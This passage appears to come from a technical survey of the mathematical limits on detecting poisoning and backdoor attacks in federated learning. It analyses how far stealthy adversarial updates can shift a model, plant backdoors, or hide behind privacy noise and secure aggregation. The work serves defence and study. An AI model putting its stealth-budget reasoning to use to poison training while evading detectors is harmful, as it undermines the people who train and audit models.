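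A server can also use trusted data to remove backdoors rather than to detect adversarial updates. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that the server holds a clean dataset equal to 1% to 4% of the total training data and briefly retrains the combined model on it after each aggregation. They classify backdoor attacks by δ, the distance between the average adversarial update and the average honest one. They argue that detection stops attacks above some value δ₁ and that retraining removes backdoors below some value δ₂. An attacker could then succeed only when δ is between δ₂ and δ₁, and they conjecture that the right combination of defences can close this gap.

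Their arguments for the two limits are informal, and the distance δ does not account for how much honest updates vary. In the earlier two-coordinate example, shifts of equal length could differ a hundredfold in KL divergence, so δ alone cannot determine whether a detector will catch an attack. Retraining still avoids the limits on detection, because it can weaken a backdoor without identifying the client that planted it.

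## How much harm an undetectable update can do

To stay hidden, an adversary must send updates distributed almost like honest ones, which limits how far it can push the model. The limit depends on the divergence D(Q‖P) between the adversarial distribution Q and the honest distribution P, on how much honest updates vary, and on whether the server knows P.

### From a divergence to a shift

Let the adversary have a budget ε, so that D(Q‖P) is at most ε. Suppose that honest updates have mean μ and are *sub-Gaussian* with scale σ, which means that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Formally, for every vector u of length 1 and every number λ,

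ln E_P[exp(λ u·(x − μ))] ≤ λ²σ²/2,

where E_P is the average under P. For any function f of the update, its average under Q satisfies

E_Q[f] ≤ D(Q‖P) + ln E_P[exp(f)].

To prove this, let R be the distribution with density p(x)exp(f(x))/E_P[exp(f)]. Then D(Q‖R) equals D(Q‖P) − E_Q[f] + ln E_P[exp(f)], and a KL divergence is never negative.

Now let f be λ u·(x − μ) with λ positive. Its average under Q is λ times the adversary's shift in the direction u, so

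shift ≤ ε/λ + λσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2ε)/σ, which gives

shift ≤ σ√(2ε).

A Gaussian whose mean moves by δ has a divergence of δ²/(2σ²), so it attains this limit. If the divergence is at most 0.02 nats, every detector's average error is at least 0.45, and the adversary can shift the mean by at most 0.2σ in any direction.

The argument also works for other quantities. Suppose the server measures the model's loss on held-out data after adding one update, and this loss is sub-Gaussian with scale 0.01 when the update is honest. An adversary with a budget of 0.02 nats can raise the average loss by at most 0.002.

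The order of the two distributions matters. Suppose an adversary sends honest updates 98% of the time and an enormous vector otherwise. D(P‖Q) is only about 0.02 nats, but the average shift is unbounded because the vector can be arbitrarily long. A detector's average error is close to one half, but the server can still prevent the harm by rejecting the enormous vectors, which causes no false alarms.

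The possible harm also depends on the tails of the honest distribution. Suppose an honest coordinate is zero except for one time in a million, when it takes a large fixed value. An adversary that sends that value 0.29% of the time stays within about 0.02 nats of the honest distribution but shifts the mean by 2.9 honest standard deviations, compared with 0.2 for a Gaussian coordinate whose mean is shifted at the same divergence.

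A server can avoid the problem of heavy tails by clipping, which shortens any update longer than some limit r. Every coordinate of a clipped update lies between −r and r, so it is sub-Gaussian with scale r. The shift is then at most r√(2ε) for any P. However, this guarantee is much looser for vectors with many coordinates, as the next example shows.

### A million coordinates

Suppose honest updates have a million independent Gaussian coordinates, each with standard deviation σ, so the noise in one update has a length of about 1,000σ. At 0.02 nats, the adversary's shift can have a length of at most 0.2σ, whatever its direction. If the adversary spreads the shift evenly, each coordinate moves by 0.0002σ. The attack of Baruch and colleagues moves each coordinate by one standard deviation, so its shift is 5,000 times as long. A server that relied on clipping alone would need a clipping threshold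 r of about 1,000σ to leave honest updates intact, and could guarantee only that the shift is below 200σ.

An adversary can make a larger shift in directions where honest clients' updates vary more. If every pair of coordinates has a correlation of 0.01, honest updates have a standard deviation of about 100σ in the direction that raises all coordinates equally. The adversary can then make a shift of length 20σ in that direction, or 0.02σ per coordinate, with the same divergence of 0.02 nats.

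The server's averaging reduces the effect of an undetectable update on the model. If m of N equally weighted clients are adversarial, together they shift the average by at most (m/N)σ√(2ε). For 10 adversaries among 100 clients, this is 0.02σ, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.1σ in the average of the honest updates. However, federated averaging weights clients by how many examples they hold, so an adversary that exaggerates this number gains influence without changing its update.

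### Drift over many rounds

Small shifts can still add up if the adversary repeats them. Suppose it takes part in T rounds and has to keep the total divergence below ε. The chain rule lets it divide this budget among the rounds as it likes. Equal shares produce the most drift because the shift in a round grows only as the square root of that round's share. Each round then allows a shift of σ√(2ε/T), and the total is

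drift ≤ σ√(2εT),

provided that honest updates are sub-Gaussian with scale σ given everything that came before. The table compares a total budget of 0.02 nats with an adversary that spends 0.02 nats in every round.

| Rounds | Shift per round, fixed total | Drift, fixed total | Drift, 0.02 nats per round | Best detector's error, 0.02 nats per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2σ | 0.2σ | 0.2σ | 0.460 |
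| 100 | 0.02σ | 2σ | 20σ | 0.159 |
| 500 | 0.009σ | 4.5σ | 100σ | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 0.002σ | 20σ | 2,000σ | below 10⁻²³ |

With the fixed total, the best detector's error is 0.460 in every row. The sum of T independent honest updates has a standard deviation of σ√T, and the hidden drift is always a fifth of that.

Covert communication has a similar square-root law. A sender hiding from an observer can pass only on the order of √n bits in n uses of a noisy channel. In both problems, the evidence in each step grows as the square of the signal, while the benefit grows in proportion to the signal. For covert communication, the signal is measured by its power.

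Control theorists have studied a budget per time step. Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta call an attack on a control system ε-stealthy if, roughly, the divergence between the readings it produces and normal readings is at most ε per step. The last two columns of the table show that, under such a budget, the drift and the evidence available to a server that keeps records on its clients both grow in proportion to T.

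The drift includes only what the adversary adds directly. Honest clients start the next round from the shifted model, and their updates may push it back. If they undo 1% of any displacement per round, an adversary with 0.02 nats in total can displace the model by at most 1.4σ, before the server divides by the number of clients. The adversary would do best to use most of the 0.02 nats in the last hundred rounds or so.

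Lasting differences between users help the adversary. In the earlier example, where such differences account for 10% of the variance, the standard deviation of the sum of an honest client's updates grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Over 10,000 rounds, a divergence of 0.02 nats then allows a drift of about 630σ instead of 20σ.

### The probability of planting a backdoor

A backdoor either works or it doesn't, so the average shift is not the best measure of success. Let B be the event that the model misreads a stop sign with a certain sticker after the server has added one client's update to the others. If the other updates do not depend on this client, the data-processing inequality and Pinsker's inequality give

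Q(B) ≤ P(B) + √(ε/2).

At 0.02 nats, an adversary can raise the probability of any such event by at most 0.1.

The two-outcome inequality gives a much tighter limit for rare events. If honest updates produce the backdoor by accident 1% of the time, the adversary can succeed at most 3.6% of the time, the same limit as for a detector with a 1% false alarm rate. If only one in a million honest updates produces it, the limit is 0.29%. For an adversary to succeed 90% of the time where honest updates succeed 1% of the time, the divergence must be at least 3.8 nats.

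These limits apply to an adversary that could evade even a server that knows Q. In practice the server doesn't know which sticker to test, so an update with a divergence of 3.8 nats or more may pass every detector the server runs. The inequality does not limit the harm from an update that evades only those detectors.

### Repetition and collusion

An adversary with many attempts may need to succeed only once. Suppose a backdoor persists once planted, and that in each round the adversary plants it with probability 0.29%, while an honest client does so by accident with probability one in a million. After 500 rounds, the probability that the backdoor has been planted is about three in four for the adversary and one in 2,000 for an honest client. This is consistent with the bound because the divergence between the adversary's updates and honest ones has added up to 10 nats by then.

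Collusion can break the limit on the probability of an event, but not the limit on the average's shift. The mean of an average depends only on the mean of each update, so the limit of (m/N)σ√(2ε) on its shift holds however the adversaries coordinate. If 100 colluders all send the same draw from P, their average has the correct mean, but in a direction where honest updates are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, it exceeds that mean by more than 0.5σ with probability 0.31, compared with 0.0000003 for 100 independent honest clients. Each colluder's own divergence is zero, so to limit events that depend on several updates, ε has to be the joint divergence.

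### CRFL's certificate against backdoors

The server can also limit harm by adding its own noise. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses the KL divergence to certify that a backdoor attack has not changed a model's prediction. After averaging the updates in each round, the server clips the model's parameter vector to a maximum length r, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation ν to every parameter, and sends the result to the clients. After the last round, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the model and decides each prediction by a vote among them.

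The proof compares the actual training run with an imaginary one in which nobody poisoned any data. It first bounds the divergence between the two models in the round of the attack. Both models are Gaussian with the same spread, so their divergence is their squared distance divided by 2ν². Each poisoned training step can widen the distance by only a limited amount, which depends on how strongly the loss gradient reacts to a change in the data. For R attackers,

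D ≤ (2R/ν²) Σ a_i²,

where a_i is the product of attacker i's weight in the average, the factor by which it scales up its update, its number of local steps, its learning rate, the poisoned share of each batch, the sensitivity L of the gradient to the data and the length of the backdoor pattern. If the attackers are all alike, the bound grows as R².

After the attack, the attacked and unattacked runs use the same clean data, so the data-processing inequality implies that the divergence between their models cannot grow. The server's noise makes it shrink. Because clipping keeps the two models at most 2r apart, each round multiplies the divergence by at most 2Φ(r/ν) − 1.

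The last step concerns the vote. Suppose that the leading class receives a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up a share p_B. Among all distributions of votes in which these two classes tie, the closest one has a divergence of

−ln(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²)

from the observed distribution. If the divergence between the two models is smaller than this, the clean model would have made the same prediction. For shares of 0.7 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.316 nats.

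In the default MNIST settings, one of 20 clients is an attacker. It poisons 5% of each batch, takes 30 local steps and scales its update by 10. The formula gives a divergence of at most 0.0019 nats for the experiments' backdoor pattern, which has length 0.1. The pattern could be about 13 times as long before this bound reached 0.316 nats.

These figures depend on L, which Xie and colleagues derive for logistic regression. Their derivation requires every input vector to have a length of at most 1, but they justify this by scaling inputs to between 0 and 1. If they scale each pixel separately, a 784-pixel image can have a length of up to 28. The true sensitivity would then be greater and the certified patterns shorter.

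The theorem also assumes that the loss is convex and smooth, which rules out deep networks, and that attackers poison data in a single round and behave honestly afterwards. The certificate doesn't cover a client that sends an arbitrary vector. Scaling up an update doesn't itself count as harm, because the same clients also scale up their clean updates in the hypothetical clean run.

Xie and colleagues tested logistic regression on loan records, handwritten digits and a larger set of handwritten characters. With more noise, the server could certify longer patterns, but accuracy fell. More attackers, heavier poisoning and greater scaling all shortened the patterns it could certify. Replacing the plain average with a rule that gives outliers less weight lengthened them considerably, because the bound depends directly on the attacker's weight.

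In theory, the certified length grows without limit as training continues after the attack. Xie and colleagues did not see this growth in their experiments and attribute its absence to numerical problems in calculating Φ. But at their default settings, r/ν is above 200 for all three datasets, so the true multiplier differs from 1 by less than 10⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰, and no realistic number of rounds would shrink the bound noticeably. The distance between the clean and backdoored models did fall after the attack in their experiments, but at these settings honest training is a more likely cause than the noise.

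### The harm that remains when P is unknown

If the server does not know P, an adversary no longer has to imitate it. The round's updates, taken together, only have to look as if they came from a different honest population with its own share of adversaries.

In the *contamination* model, a fraction π of the clients' updates comes from an arbitrary distribution. Let P₁ and P₂ be two possible honest populations whose total variation distance is π/(1 − π). If the honest clients follow P₁, the adversaries draw their updates from the density

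q₁(x) = ((1 − π)/π) · max(p₂(x) − p₁(x), 0).

If the honest clients follow P₂, the adversaries use the same formula with p₁ and p₂ exchanged. Both are valid densities, because the area by which one density rises above the other is the total variation distance. A randomly chosen client's update then has density

(1 − π)p₁(x) + πq₁(x) = (1 − π) · max(p₁(x), p₂(x)),

and the second case gives the same result. If each client is adversarial with probability π independently of the others, the KL divergence between the two cases is zero for any number of clients. Whatever estimate of the honest mean the server makes, in one of the two cases it will be wrong by at least half the difference between the means with probability at least ½.

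The next table shows how large a difference between honest means the adversaries can hide. The third column assumes Gaussian updates with a known standard deviation σ. The last column uses a pair of populations that also have standard deviation σ but put a small part of their probability far from the centre, in opposite directions for the two populations.

| Adversarial share | Total variation hidden | Gaussian difference hidden | Difference hidden with rare extreme values |
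|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.025σ | 0.20σ |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.28σ | 0.71σ |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.64σ | 1.15σ |
| 30% | 0.43 | 1.13σ | 1.73σ |
| 40% | 0.67 | 1.93σ | 2.83σ |

When 10% of clients are adversarial, the unavoidable error for Gaussian updates is 0.14σ. Averaging over 51 honest clients gives about the same sampling error, so a server gains little accuracy by recruiting thousands more. When 50% are adversarial, they can hide a difference of any size.

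Each of these adversaries would be fairly easy to spot for a server that knew P₁. In the 10% Gaussian case, the mean of their updates is 1.4σ above the honest mean, so by the shift inequality their divergence from P₁ is at least 0.98 nats. The best test of a single update would have an average error of 0.185. Without P₁, the server cannot tell whether the excess of high values comes from adversaries or belongs to the honest population. About 140 updates known to be honest would be enough to choose between the two populations with an error of 5%.

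The argument assumes that the adversaries know which population is the true one, which they may not. *Distributed Detection in Tree Topologies with Byzantines* (Kailkhura, Brahma and colleagues, 2013) studies corrupted sensors without this knowledge. Each sensor makes a noisy observation and reports one bit to a centre, which has to decide whether a signal is present. If corrupted sensors observe no better than honest ones, they must control at least half of the reports to reduce the centre's KL divergence to zero. If an honest sensor reports a signal with probability 0.8 when there is one and 0.1 when there is not, corrupted sensors that knew the truth would need to control only 41% of the reports.

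The sensors in this study form a tree and pass on one another's reports, so a corrupted sensor can also falsify every report it relays to the centre. If the centre has two direct neighbours with equal branches below them, corrupting one neighbour is enough. A federated server that collects updates through intermediate servers would have the same weakness.

### Federated Q-learning

Maity and Mitra apply the contamination argument to Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state of an environment, with later rewards discounted. Their lower bound uses an environment with one state and one action. If the mean reward is μ and each step counts for a fraction g of the one before, the value is μ/(1 − g). Each client reports T rewards, and an honest client's rewards come from a Gaussian with standard deviation R̄. The adversaries fabricate whole lists of T rewards, so the total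 variation they can hide is between distributions of lists, not of single rewards.

The divergence between two honest lists is T times that of a single reward, so the largest difference in mean reward that adversaries can hide shrinks as 1/√T. Pinsker's inequality shows that this difference is at least 2πR̄/√T. When 10% of clients are adversaries, the bound is 0.2R̄/√T and the exact value is 0.28R̄/√T. The difference causes an error in the estimated value of order πR̄/((1 − g)√T), however many clients take part. With R̄ = 1, g = 0.9 and 10,000 rewards per client, the same share of adversaries can cause an error of about 0.014. Quadrupling the number of rewards per client would halve this error.

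Their algorithm comes close to this limit. The server sends out its current table of estimates and holds it fixed while each client gathers a batch of samples. The client averages the batch and replies once, and the server combines the replies with a trimmed mean, which discounts extreme values. Averaging first reduces the spread of honest replies and so leaves adversaries less variation to hide in. With N clients and a probability λ of visiting the rarest state and action, the error is, up to logarithmic factors and the effect of discounting, at most of order

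R̄/√(λNT) + πR̄/√(λT).

The first term is ordinary sampling error, which falls as the number of clients grows. The second depends on π and T in the same way as the lower bound. An appendix extends the lower bound to include λ, since only about λT of a client's samples give any information about the rarest pair.

The upper bound grows with the discount factor g as (1 − g)^(−5/2), and the lower bound grows as 1/(1 − g). At g = 0.99, this difference alone leaves a factor of 1,000 between the bounds, though Maity and Mitra describe them as nearly matching.

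### Lower bounds for aggregation rules

Differences between honest clients create the same ambiguity even without randomness. Suppose up to 10 of 100 clients are adversarial, and 80 clients send 0, 10 send a and 10 send −a. Either group of 10 could be the adversaries. The average of the honest updates is −a/9 if the adversaries sent a, and a/9 if they sent −a, so any result the server chooses is at least a/9 from one of these averages. If the honest updates have a standard deviation of ζ, a is 3.2ζ and the unavoidable error is 0.35ζ. The square of this error is 0.125ζ², which is the limit Bareilles and colleagues proved for every aggregation rule with these numbers of clients.

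Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, extend this argument to the end of training. They show that f adversaries among n clients can leave the final loss above its minimum by an amount of order (f/n)·ζ²/μ, where ζ² now bounds how much honest clients' gradients differ and μ measures how steeply the loss rises away from the minimum. This lower bound holds even if the adversaries only fabricate data and otherwise follow the protocol.

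Adversaries also slow training. When sampling noise is the main obstacle, 100 honest clients need about a hundredth as many rounds as one client to reach a given accuracy. The lower bound of Farhadkhani and colleagues replaces the factor 1/n with (1 + f)/n, where n is the number of clients and f is the number of adversaries, so with 10 adversaries the speed-up falls from 100-fold to about 9-fold.

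They also prove that a server using momentum and a trimmed mean can attain these limits against adversaries that send arbitrary vectors, as long as the loss is about equally curved in all directions. In the worst case, an adversary therefore gains little by sending arbitrary vectors instead of following the protocol with fabricated data. Their results cover losses that satisfy a condition somewhat weaker than strong convexity, but a deep network's loss may not satisfy it.

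A poorly chosen aggregation rule can allow far more harm than these lower bounds make unavoidable. For Gaussian updates with independent coordinates, adversaries who send 10% of the updates can hide a difference of length 0.28σ, regardless of the number of coordinates. But a rule that treats each coordinate separately lets them cause an error in every coordinate at once, so the length of the total error grows as the square root of the number of coordinates.

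Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, compare several rules in this respect. They assume only that the variance of the gradient is limited in every direction. For m clients with n examples each and d parameters, they prove that the error of any method is at least of order

√(π/n + d/(mn)).

The first term has √π rather than π because the adversaries can exploit rare extreme values, as in the last column of the table. Zhu and colleagues give an error of order √(πd/n + d²/(mn)), ignoring logarithmic factors, for the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean. With a million parameters, this is 1,000 times the lower bound. Some of their own rules come within logarithmic factors of the lower bound, but the versions they analyse need computation that grows at least as the cube of d. They cite faster variants that could bring the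 computation close to that of the median.

Compressing what clients send can also strengthen an attack. In *Robust Testing and Estimation under Manipulation Attacks* by Acharya, Sun and Zhang (2021), a server estimates an unknown distribution over k categories from n users, who each hold one draw from it. An adversary sees every message and can replace a fraction π of them. If users send their data in full, the estimate's total variation error is of order √(k/n) + π, so adding users does not remove the π term.

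If each user may send only b bits, too few to identify a category, the second term grows to order π√(k/2ᵇ). With 1,024 categories, 4 bits per user and 5% of users under the adversary's control, it rises from about 0.05 to about 0.4, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Two honest distributions produce more similar messages when the messages are shorter, so the adversary has to alter fewer of them to make the distributions look alike. Acharya and colleagues prove a similar effect when users add noise to their messages for privacy.

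## Privacy noise and masking as limits on detection

Clients often alter an update before sending it, by adding noise to protect their data, compressing the update to save bandwidth, or masking it so that the server learns only a sum over many clients. If honest and adversarial clients do this in the same way, the data-processing inequality implies that the KL divergence between the messages the server receives is at most the divergence between the original updates. These changes can therefore make detection harder but not easier. An adversary may not follow the same procedure, though, and the results below depend heavily on whether it does.

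### Noise added to every update

Suppose every client adds independent Gaussian noise with variance τ² to each coordinate. In the one-coordinate example, honest values then follow N(0, σ² + τ²) and adversarial ones N(δ, σ² + τ²), so the divergence falls from δ²/(2σ²) to

D = δ²/(2(σ² + τ²)).

The table shows the effect on an adversary with a shift of 2σ.

| Noise τ | KL divergence (nats) | Smallest average error | Missed detections at α = 0.01 |
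|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.159 | 0.628 |
| σ | 1 | 0.240 | 0.819 |
| 3σ | 0.2 | 0.376 | 0.955 |
| 10σ | 0.02 | 0.460 | 0.983 |

If clients draw fresh noise in every round, a server that can follow a client over time can average the noise out. The noise reduces the divergence per round by a factor of 1 + τ²/σ², so when τ = 3σ, the server needs ten times as many rounds to reach the same total divergence.

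Evidence spread over many coordinates can also survive the noise. With covariance matrix Σ and shift μ, the divergence becomes ½μᵀ(Σ + τ²I)⁻¹μ, where I is the identity matrix. In the earlier example, a shift of 0.08σ in each of a million independent coordinates gave 3,200 nats. Noise of 10σ reduces this to 32 nats, at which a test can still achieve an error of about 0.00003. If every pair of coordinates instead has a correlation of 0.01, the same noise lowers the divergence only from 0.320 to 0.317 nats, because honest updates already vary so much in the direction of the shift that the noise adds about 1% to their variance. Noise therefore hides an attack best in directions where honest updates varied little before it was added.

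Compression can also limit detection. If a client sends a random 1% of its coordinates, the divergence in the independent case falls from 3,200 nats to about 32. CRFL's smoothing noise does not affect detection because the server adds it after receiving the updates.

### Masked updates and sums over groups

*Secure aggregation* hides each update completely. In one common scheme, every pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its message and the other subtracts, modulo a large prime. A single masked message is uniformly distributed whatever the update was, so the divergence between honest and adversarial messages is zero. The random numbers cancel when the server adds all the messages, so it learns the sum of the updates.

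If one of 100 clients shifts its value by 2σ, the sum has variance 100σ² and the divergence between an attacked round and a clean one is 0.02 nats. The best test for an attack has an error rate of 0.460. If all honest clients share one distribution, the sum contains no information about which client is adversarial.

A large group of adversaries can still be detected under secure aggregation. The earlier test for 30 adversaries among 100 clients used only the sum of the values, so its error would stay at 0.067. Secure aggregation would, however, make it impossible to identify the 30.

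*FedGT* (2023) recovers some of the lost information with group testing. The server assigns the clients to overlapping groups and learns only the sum of each group's updates. It tests each sum for signs of an adversary, uses the pattern of positive results to infer which clients are probably responsible, and excludes them. The remaining clients then take part in ordinary secure aggregation.

If 100 clients are arranged in a ten-by-ten grid, the server can be shown the sum of each row and each column instead of only the total. For one adversary with a shift of 2σ, the 20 sums give a divergence of 0.38 nats, compared with 0.02 for the total and 2 for the individual updates. The error in deciding whether a particular client is adversarial or all clients are honest falls to 0.331. Privacy is weaker, however, because each update is now masked in sums of 10 updates instead of 100.

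### Differential privacy as a limit on tests

*Differential privacy* is a formal guarantee about how much a randomised output can reveal. A mechanism satisfies (ε, η)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set S of outputs,

P(output in S, first dataset) ≤ e^ε · P(output in S, second dataset) + η.

Here ε is the privacy parameter, not the divergence budget of the previous section. η is a small allowance for failure, which most papers write as δ. Smaller values mean stronger privacy.

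*Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) derives a limit on tests from this definition. Suppose an observer must decide which dataset produced the output, and let S be the set of outputs for which the observer chooses the first. The left-hand side is then 1 − α and the probability on the right is β, so α + e^ε β ≥ 1 − η. Exchanging the datasets gives e^ε α + β ≥ 1 − η. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) states that the two conditions together are equivalent to the definition, so differential privacy is a restriction on the two error rates. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) describes this restriction as a piecewise linear lower bound on the curve relating α and β.

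For η = 0, adding the two inequalities shows that the average error is at least 1/(1 + e^ε). This is 0.475 at ε = 0.1, 0.269 at ε = 1 and 0.007 at ε = 5. *The Symmetric alpha-Stable Privacy Mechanism* (2023), which credits the connection to Wasserman and Zhou, suggests choosing the error rates first and calculating ε from them. An observer with equal error rates is wrong at least 40% of the time if ε is at most ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

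The guarantee also limits the KL divergence. When η = 0, the ratio of the two densities always lies between e^−ε and e^ε. The divergence is largest if the ratio takes only those two extreme values, which gives

D ≤ ε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1),

or roughly ε²/2 when ε is small.

This form is useful over many rounds. At ε = 0.1 the divergence is at most 0.005 nats per round, so by the chain rule it is at most 0.5 nats after 100 rounds, and every test has an error of at least 0.257. Adding the privacy parameters instead gives a total of ε = 10, which implies only that the error is at least 0.00005.

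### Adversaries before and after the mechanism

Differential privacy was designed to stop observers from learning about a client's data, and a server that looks for poisoned data is one of those observers. Suppose an adversarial client poisons its dataset, then computes and randomises its update as the protocol requires. If the ε-differential privacy guarantee covers any change to a client's whole dataset, the server's error in distinguishing the poisoned dataset from a clean one is at least 1/(1 + e^ε).

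Many systems protect only single records. Changing k records multiplies the privacy parameter ε by k, so a client that poisons 30 records at ε = 0.1 is protected only as if ε were 3. The lower bound on the server's error then falls from 0.475 to 0.047.

An adversary that can alter the message after the noise has been added is not bound by the definition, but it can still exploit the noise. Ünsal and Önen (2021), in *A Statistical Threshold for Adversarial Classification in Laplace Mechanisms*, study an adversary that biases the output of a private computation and tries to remain undetected. The computation adds noise from the Laplace distribution with scale s/ε, where s is the largest change that one record can cause. A bias of B gives a divergence of

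D = x + e^−x − 1, where x = Bε/s.

An adversary limited to a divergence of 0.02 nats can use x = 0.207. The resulting bias is about a fifth of the largest effect one record can have at ε = 1 and about twice that effect at ε = 0.1, so stronger privacy allows a larger attack.

*Adversarial Classification under Gaussian Mechanism* (Ünsal and Önen, 2022) extends the analysis to an adversary that inserts extra data before Gaussian noise is added. *Chernoff Information as a Privacy Constraint for Adversarial Classification and Membership Advantage* (2024) also considers an attacker that knows the privacy settings and sizes its attack accordingly.

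In federated learning, an adversary that omitted the noise would be easy to detect. With a million independent coordinates and noise of 3σ, honest messages have length about 3,160σ, while an update without noise has length about 1,000σ. But the adversary can add both noise and a shift to its update. With a divergence of 0.02 nats, it can shift the mean of its message by 0.63σ in any direction, compared with 0.2σ if nobody adds noise.

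Ng, Berrett and Yu (2026), in *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination*, show how much depends on the order of events. In their setting, each of K clients holds n values with variance 1 and releases a private statistic, and a server estimates the mean. Each client's data are corrupted with probability π before the privacy mechanism runs. Up to logarithmic factors, the smallest possible squared error is of the order of the largest of three terms:

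1/(nK), 1/(n²Kε²) and π²/n.

The three terms represent sampling error, privacy and contamination, and none depends on both the contamination fraction π and the privacy parameter ε. With 1,000 clients, 100 values each and 10% contamination, the contamination term is 0.0001. Ignoring constants, the privacy term exceeds this only when ε is below about 0.03, so milder privacy adds very little error.

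This separation requires all clients to have equally large datasets and equal privacy parameters. Ng and colleagues find that when these differ across clients, the combined error can exceed the error from either privacy or contamination alone. They also cite earlier work in which a term that depends on both π and ε is unavoidable because the adversary alters messages after the mechanism has run. Acharya and colleagues' result on noisy messages belongs to this second case.

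### A privacy budget in bits

Palanciyan's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Privacy Robustness Trade-Off Analysis in Decentralised Federated learning* (2025), connects privacy to detection through *mutual information*. The mutual information I(X; Z) is how much observing Z reduces uncertainty about X on average. It is zero if X and Z are independent.

Let V be 0 for an honest client and 1 for an adversarial one, let X be the client's update before it adds noise, and let Z = X + Y be what the detector sees. Palanciyan assumes that the noise Y is independent of both X and V, and that the privacy mechanism limits I(X; Z) to b bits. The noisy message then depends on the client's honesty only through X, so the information splits into two parts:

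I(X; Z) = I(X; Z | V) + I(V; Z).

The first part is the information Z gives about the update when the client's honesty is already known. It cannot be negative, so I(V; Z) ≤ b. The message therefore gives a detector no more information about whether the client is honest than about its update.

*Fano's inequality* converts this into an error probability. For a yes-or-no question, the uncertainty that remains after seeing Z is at most H(e), where e is the detector's error probability and

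H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

is the binary entropy. If honest and adversarial clients are equally likely, the initial uncertainty is one bit and at least 1 − b remains. Hence

e ≥ H⁻¹(1 − b),

where H⁻¹ gives the solution between 0 and ½. A budget of 0.01 bits guarantees an error of at least 0.441, a budget of 0.1 bits an error of at least 0.316, and a budget of 0.5 bits an error of at least 0.110. At one bit the bound reaches zero.

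No better bound exists for a given value of I(V; Z). Suppose the detector sees only whether a message is large or small, and a message is large with probability 0.316 if the client is honest and 0.684 if it is adversarial. The information about honesty is then 0.1 bits, and the best test has an error of exactly 0.316.

The information is also a combination of KL divergences. Write P′ and Q′ for the distributions of honest and adversarial messages, and M for their equal mixture. With equal priors,

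I(V; Z) = ½D(P′‖M) + ½D(Q′‖M),

which is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* between P′ and Q′. Dividing by ln 2 converts it from nats to bits. M already contains half of each distribution, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence never exceeds one bit, even if both KL divergences are infinite. In the earlier example with two uniform distributions that overlap on 99% of their range, it is only 0.01 bits. Fano's inequality then guarantees an error of 0.441, where the KL bounds gave nothing. The exact error is 0.495.

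In the other direction, the convexity of the KL divergence gives

I(V; Z) ≤ [D(P′‖Q′) + D(Q′‖P′)]/(4 ln 2) bits.

So a small KL divergence implies little information about honesty, but going through information gives a loose bound on the detection error. For a shift of 2σ and noise of 3σ, both divergences are 0.2 nats, and this formula gives at most 0.144 bits of information. Fano's inequality then gives an error of at least 0.28, while applying Pinsker's inequality directly to the divergence gives at least 0.342. The exact information is 0.069 bits, which raises Fano's bound to 0.347, and the exact error is 0.376.

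### Conditions on the budget argument

Palanciyan's inequality is correct under its assumptions, several of which are demanding. The noise must be independent of V, so adversarial clients must add it just as honest ones do. The bound does not apply to a client that replaces its message after the mechanism has run.

The budget b must also cover adversarial updates, so I(X; Z) has to be calculated for the mixture of honest and adversarial updates. A message can carry far more information about a large adversarial update than about an honest one. Suppose clients add noise of 3σ, which limits the information about an honest Gaussian update to 0.076 bits. Setting b to 0.076 bits would imply an error of at least 0.339, but if adversaries shift their updates by 20σ, the best test has an error of 0.0008.

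Palanciyan considers a version of this problem in which the adversary increases the variance of its updates. The noise variance in the thesis is σ²/(2^(2b) − 1), or 6.7σ² for a budget of b = 0.1 bits. If adversarial updates have ten times the honest variance, the budget rises from 0.1 to 0.66 bits under the same formula, and the lower bound on the error falls from 0.316 to 0.064. Palanciyan concludes that a larger variance may help the detector.

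Raising the budget improves detection, but much less than the fall in the bound suggests. If all the distributions are Gaussian with mean zero, the error falls from 0.5, when the adversary's variance equals the honest variance, to 0.408. A falling lower bound allows better detection but does not guarantee it. If adversarial and honest updates have the same distribution, the error stays at 0.5 for every budget, even though the bound drops to zero as the budget rises to one bit.

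The budget is hard to keep below one bit because it has to cover everything the detector observes. A budget of 0.1 bits per round allows up to one bit over ten rounds. With 0.1 bits for each of a million independent coordinates, the total is 100,000 bits and the bound no longer limits detection. To keep the total for one update at 0.1 bits, each client would have to add noise of about 2,700σ to every coordinate. Averaging over 100 clients would still leave about 270σ of noise in every coordinate of the model's update.

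Two mechanisms with the same privacy budget can also affect detection differently. *Hypothesis Testing under Mutual Information Privacy Constraints in the High Privacy Regime* (2017) measures privacy by mutual information as well, but searches for the mechanism that makes missed detections fall as fast as possible within a small budget. A designer who knows which differences matter for the test can try to preserve them and add noise to other features of the data.

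### The Delft simulation

Palanciyan also simulated a network without a central server. Twenty nodes, two of them adversarial, trained a small digit-recognition network on separate parts of the MNIST dataset for 50 rounds and exchanged messages with their neighbours. Each node measured how far each neighbour's message lay from the median of the messages it received. It flagged neighbours that deviated too much, took a majority vote over several rounds, and excluded those it flagged persistently.

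The nodes protected their messages with Gaussian noise, pairwise masking, or *subspace perturbation*, which puts noise into a part of the messages that does not affect the final result. The adversaries used five attacks: replacing their models with random numbers, adding Gaussian noise to them, using ALIE with z = 0.08, reversing the sign of every parameter, or training on wrongly labelled digits. For the Gaussian noise attack, Palanciyan gives a variance of 10 in the text and 100 in a table.

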